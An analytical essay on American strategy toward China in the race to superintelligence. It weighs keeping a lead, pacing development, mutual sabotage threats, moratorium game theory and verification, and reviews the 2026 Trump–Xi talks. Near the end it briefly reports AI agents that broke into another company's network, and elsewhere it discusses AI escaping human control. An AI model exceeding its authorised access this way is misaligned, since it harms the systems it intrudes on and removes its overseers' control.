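American leaders have to choose a policy before they can be sure what China wants. They could race to superintelligence, keep a limited lead and use it for safety work, threaten to sabotage any rival's project, or agree with China that both will hold back. Keeping a lead appeals to people who build AI and fear it, because it seems to protect against both a careless American project and a Chinese victory.

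### The argument for a lead

The argument has four premises:

1. A lead over China gives American developers time for safety work.
2. They will use the time for safety work.
3. Widening the lead will not provoke China into racing.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the extra risk of keeping it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay makes the best-known case for keeping a lead. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his prediction that superintelligence would bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". A country that believes this can't let a rival overtake it. But if it is a year ahead, it can stop for a few months when its systems become dangerous and still finish first.

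The first premise is sound within limits. Developers who are six months ahead and stop for six months have no lead left for the next danger. A lead over China also does little for a company whose American rivals refuse to stop. And extra time helps only developers who can halt when a test goes badly, an ability that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call capability restraint. Much safety research consists of testing models for dangerous abilities, which is of little use to a company that can't act on the results.

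Companies have sometimes behaved as the second premise predicts. Anthropic promises to delay a dangerous model when it has a clear lead, and both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some work in the summer of 2026. But OpenAI broke a promise to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligence, according to press reports that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite. It disbanded the team in 2024.

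President Trump treats America's lead as a reason not to slow down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him in September 2026 as saying that America was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and was "not going to be putting on brakes". A bigger lead would give him more time for safety, but he has shown no wish to use the time that way.

The third premise depends partly on how the leader says it would use its lead. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei wrote in 2024 about using AI for "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", presumably referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official who read this would have good reason to fear a wider American lead. The premise would be easier to defend if America offered China some security if it came second, such as a guaranteed share of the benefits.

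Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* states the fourth premise, that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules for AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter.

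Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a similar doubt. A country with the most advanced AI might be able to defeat one that had only today's systems, yet have no decisive advantage over one whose AI was nearly as good. If so, falling three months behind China would hurt American companies without leaving the United States at China's mercy.

### Amodei's plan to slow down from the front

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) tried to turn the argument for keeping a lead into a plan. He had long thought that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. By September 2026 he no longer thought investing in safety was enough, and he wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that precautions could keep up. One of his reasons was how fast AI had been advancing since about that summer.

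*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes three steps for pacing AI development without halting model training. First, independent evaluators would work inside AI companies and check whether the safeguards worked. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate their pace, and finally countries around the world would do the same.

The second step would address the fear of OpenAI that makes Anthropic hurry. But until China joins, American companies can slow down only for as long as their lead lasts. Amodei therefore wants to widen that lead and keep the export controls on chips. He reached the same conclusion in early 2025, when he wrote that DeepSeek's success made these controls "even more existentially important", a passage ChinaTalk quoted at the start of an interview with him.

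The controls that gain time for the first two steps could make the third harder. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times* calling the plan an attempt to curb China's AI and exclude the country from global governance. Beijing may have more reason to negotiate when it has no hope of overtaking, as a defender of Amodei could argue, but a government in second place could also spend the time building its own chips and negotiate later from a better position.

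Bauschard sees a deeper contradiction in how Amodei warns that AI may escape human control yet wants America to gain an overwhelming advantage from it. Gaining that advantage assumes that Americans will still control the AI. Amodei could answer that he hopes to keep that control through pacing, but this works only if the slowdown lasts long enough.

### How large a lead would be enough

Zilan Qian asked people in Washington this question in 2026 and got no clear answer. In the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a lead is large enough once it equals the follower's enmity, but the required lead grows if widening the lead makes the follower more hostile.

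Whether to race, keep a lead or seek an agreement depends mostly on how long safety work takes. If developers need three months to test a model and fix its faults, a six-month lead is more than enough. If they need ten years to learn how to control a superintelligence, no lead that anyone now claims would be enough, and only an agreement could give them the time. People who think the problem is very hard should therefore care less about whether America is six or nine months ahead.

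ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates how much of its lead the US would lose by slowing down. It puts Chinese companies six to seven months behind American ones in late 2026, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. It compares the Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader, because they can train on the answers of American models, copy methods that have already worked and buy the same specialised data more cheaply.

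If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would wait six months longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk thinks such delays would probably preserve the real gap between them and might even widen it, but acknowledges that they would not slow the growth of capabilities. A company could use an unreleased model to build its successor, so the delay would do more to protect customers than to prevent loss of control inside the laboratory.

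Limits on computing power would slow development itself. ChinaTalk expects them to shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before. If a step took ten times as much, a company that gave up half its computers would fall behind by less than a third of a step. This estimate assumes that China remains short of chips, which becomes less certain the longer the slowdown lasts. If the estimate is right, the United States could regulate its own companies for a while without waiting for China.

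### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions behind the case for racing, which they don't defend, and ask what else would follow from them. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments know this and act rationally to survive.

If both are true, China would see a nearly finished American superintelligence as a threat to its existence, because the system might disable China's nuclear weapons. China would then have a reason to attack American data centres or chip factories first, perhaps using hackers or conventional weapons to try to keep the war small. America could escape this danger if China did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then America would have no rival to race against. America could try to keep the project secret, but the data centres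 would be hard to hide. China might also hold back if it still expected to win, but that would require a close race, which would leave no spare time for safety.

A wider lead leaves more time for safety work, but it also makes it clearer to the rival that it is about to lose. Similarly, good security keeps Chinese spies from stealing American models and erasing the lead, but it gives China more reason to use force.

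Katzke and Futerman also think the assumptions imply a greater risk of losing control. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability, since rivals could otherwise keep up, and such a jump leaves little time to adapt safety methods. A system that could defeat any army would also be the worst one to lose control of. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower the rest of their own country. An American victory might then end the democracy that supporters of racing want to protect.

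The argument applies only to people who hold both assumptions, so an official who wants America to lead in chips and drones but thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can ignore it. Katzke and Futerman accept that such a general lead is a different goal. A supporter of racing could also object that China may not understand superintelligence now but will later. Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen if and when Beijing mobilised. On that view, America has a reason to build superintelligence before Beijing mobilises, even though nobody is racing against it yet.

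Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, which is another name for the assurance game. In their example each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. When a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better when

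10q > 1 + q, or q > 1/9.

A country would therefore need to be only about 11 percent confident that its rival would also hold back, which is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But the result depends heavily on the value of 0 they assign to holding back alone. Elsewhere they say that a government would consider falling under a rival's control as bad as extinction. If holding back alone is worth −10 instead, the country needs to be about 58 percent confident, so inspections would have to provide much more assurance.

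### Whether to race if the rival does not

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by changing the payoffs that supporters of racing assume. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, subtract something for the dangers of a race, then subtract something more because winning may not bring a decisive advantage. The numbers, which they mean only as a ranking, are for one country:

| Outcome | As supporters of racing see it | With the dangers of a race | With doubts about the prize |
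|---|---|---|---|
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They support the first change by citing several independent dangers, including AI that escapes control, deliberate misuse and war. Technical work on control would remove only the first of these dangers. Protection against the others depends on laws, agreements and public debate, which nobody can speed up at will. A race also gives researchers less time to learn from each generation of AI. If progress is twice as fast, a safety team has half as long to study a model before a stronger one replaces it.

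They doubt that winning the race would bring dominance, partly because a leader will struggle to get far enough ahead if a rival can steal its models. They report that experts usually place AI companies at the second or third of five levels of security, while only the fifth would reliably keep out the best-resourced state hackers.

They conclude from the last column that racing is no longer always the better choice. This result is weaker than it sounds, because racing does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Even a slight doubt that China would hold back would therefore be enough to justify racing.

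They count the dangers of a race only when both countries race, although a single hasty developer could also lose control of its AI. If that risk lowered the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 2.5, a country would do better to hold back as long as it put the chance that China would race below one in three. This change makes their case much stronger, and also more dependent on what China is likely to do.

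### When a moratorium would serve a country's own interest

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. A critic at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that a pause would give China an enormous advantage, and cited Eddie Wu's plans for superintelligence at Alibaba. Roussel and colleagues built their model to test whether a country would ever stop for purely selfish reasons.

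In the model, a country whose rival has paused does better by pausing too when

C > (W / r)(1 − e^(−B))L − 1.

C is the harm of a catastrophe, measured in multiples of the benefit of a safe victory. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and r is the risk of catastrophe from racing, which Roussel and colleagues set at 15 percent. L is the country's chance of losing if both sides behave the same way, and B is how much racing improves its chances against a rival that has paused. A similar formula applies to a country whose rival races.

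The table gives the level of harm above which a country pauses, assuming the low technological uncertainty in the paper's main example. In the last two rows, the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both sides behave alike.

| Country | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rival, winner takes all | Above 1.6 | Above 8.9 |
| Equal rival, winner's advantage of 0.7 | Above 0.8 | Above 5.9 |
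| Leader, winner takes all | Always | Above 1.4 |
| Follower, winner takes all | Above 3.6 | Above 16.4 |

A large lead makes it easy for the leader to pause but harder to get the follower to join. The follower has to fear a catastrophe more than twice as much as an equal rival would before it agrees to pause. If both countries put the harm at 2, the leader pauses and the follower races, whereas two equal rivals could have paused together. If both put it above 3.6, they both pause without needing to trust each other. Widening the American lead to bargain with China later may therefore make an agreement less attractive to Beijing, unless Beijing is already very afraid of losing control of AI.

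Another approach, suggested by the second row, is to let the loser keep more, for example by promising to share medical and economic benefits. This makes a pause attractive to governments that fear catastrophe less. But the promise would have to be believable, and a country with a decisive advantage could break it.

The model makes a pause look better than it might be in practice, because it assumes that a country removes all the risk by pausing. It has no option between pausing and racing, so it can't represent Amodei's plan to continue more slowly. Roussel and colleagues suspect that such a middle course would be rational only in very specific circumstances. They also treat each country as a single player, although an American president has to win elections and may care more about the next four years than about a distant catastrophe.

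### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025 that the great powers should deter one another from building superintelligence. They called the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, any country that tried to build superintelligence could expect its rivals to wreck the project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattack and, as a last resort, by bombing the data centres. Katzke and Futerman fear that such attacks could cause a war, while Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of them will keep countries from trying.

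Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the proposal deserves study but doubt that it would last. Threats against large data centres don't stop researchers from finding better algorithms, which might eventually let a dangerous project run without one. Companies would also strengthen their defences. Once hackers could no longer get in, governments could attack only with missiles, and one might fire them at a building because of a mistaken report about what was inside.

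Deterrence also requires both governments to take superintelligence seriously before anyone builds it. If Chinese leaders think it is far off, they have no reason to threaten an American project, and American companies have nothing to fear from them. Deterrence would start to work at about the time Chinese leaders came to believe that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, which is also when they would be most tempted to race.

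### Preparing to slow down later

A government could also postpone the choice and prepare for several outcomes. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* defends lab employees' call for tools to pace AI development. It argues that nobody knows whether the world will need to slow down, but that companies and governments will have no time to arrange a slowdown if they wait until the need is obvious. OpenAI endorsed the employees' letter and said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would have to pace it.

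Preparation requires giving up little and doesn't depend on a settled view about China. Governments could develop ways to monitor training runs, for example, while companies continued to compete. The weakness is that people may never agree that it is time to use these tools. A company in a close race will usually have a reason to delay until it has built one more model.

### Which arguments depend on China's aims

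Better information about China would affect these proposals differently:

| Proposal or argument | If China is racing | If China is not racing |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a lead | A pause longer than the lead could let China finish first | A pause is safer, but China might start later |
| *The Manhattan Trap* | The danger of war is greatest | War is less likely, but America could still lose control or give too much power to a few people |
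| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case | They take no position if the rival is certain to race | America has no urgent need to race |
| A joint moratorium | Possible if both governments fear catastrophe enough | Easier, because China expects less from winning |
| Deterrence by sabotage | China has a project to deter | China has nothing to deter and little reason to make threats |

Katzke and Futerman give an example that shows how much China's aims can matter. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance that it will lose control. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about its own survival would go ahead. If it learned that the chance of China building superintelligence was really 5 percent, it would hold back.

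The same government would also hold back if it learned that its own risk of losing control was 25 percent, even if its view of China stayed the same. Americans can study whether their own systems are safe even if they can't find out what Beijing wants.

### How each side could learn the other's aims

Actions are better evidence of a rival's aims than words, especially actions that would set back a government that was racing. Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China is racing. Xi then gives a speech about restraint, and the analyst thinks the probability of such a speech is 90 percent if China is racing and 95 percent if it isn't. The analyst's estimate should fall only to 49 percent. If Beijing instead stopped a leading company from training a self-improving model, and the analyst thought the probability of that was 10 percent if China is racing and 60 percent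 if it isn't, the estimate should fall to 14 percent.

America could send similar signals, for example by making its companies wait longer before they use new models for AI research. But such signals show only what a government is willing to give up now. Its next leader may want something different, and so may the current one once superintelligence looks closer.

Governments can also monitor computing power. Katzke and Futerman think satellites would easily detect the construction that a superintelligence project needs today. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips could fill some of the gaps. These methods are good at showing a country's capacity but much worse at showing its aims. For example, a foreign satellite would have detected almost nothing when OpenAI shifted computing power between models in August 2026.

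Inspectors inside a data centre could learn more by checking records of training runs and seeing how much capacity went to research rather than customers. But they might also learn secrets that would help their own country. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Coe and Vaynman, who think arms control is so rare mainly because it is hard for a country to reveal enough to prove that it is complying without revealing so much that it becomes vulnerable. Trump expressed the leading country's side of the problem in September 2026, when he told reporters that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

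Katzke and Futerman were optimistic in December 2024 because they expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from ordinary AI, and because they thought countries could keep military systems out of the buildings that inspectors visited. Their first point looks weaker two years later. American companies now use the same models to serve customers and to do AI research, so inspectors would have to judge how a company uses its models as well as how it trains them. Inspectors would also need to know where to go, and a small team with a new method could work in an undeclared building, as Soviet biologists did.

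However, a treaty doesn't have to establish what either side wants. If both countries agreed not to train models above a certain size, inspectors would only have to check the size of the training runs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that verification alone may not be enough. If a country would gain by cheating even when its rival kept the agreement, the agreement would also need penalties, such as severe economic sanctions. They admit that nobody has yet proposed many concrete penalties that would be strong enough.

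### Where the talks stand in December 2026

The current talks began with a meeting between Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the two governments had agreed to start a dialogue on AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they would draw up a protocol, particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Both governments have reason to want this, whatever they think about superintelligence, because criminals with a powerful model could attack either country.

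After a second summit in Washington in September, the two governments published nearly identical accounts of a dialogue but gave it different names. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both said the two sides would discuss risks and benefits, hold another exchange by or in November, and set up a channel for reporting incidents. According to CBS News, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese text used "AI".

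The incident channel may be the most useful result so far. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack, though Beijing might not believe it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up minimum guardrails for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed a definition. Since he uses the word for all AI, this doesn't show that they discussed machines more capable than people. Three days earlier, the United States had restricted the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies, so it was negotiating about safety while widening its lead over China.

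Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on 28 November that neither government had explained how the leaders' agreement on military AI would work. Xi's 2024 commitment with President Biden was narrower, covering only decisions to use nuclear weapons. None of these announcements mentions a limit on training, a pause in work on superintelligence or inspections of data centres.
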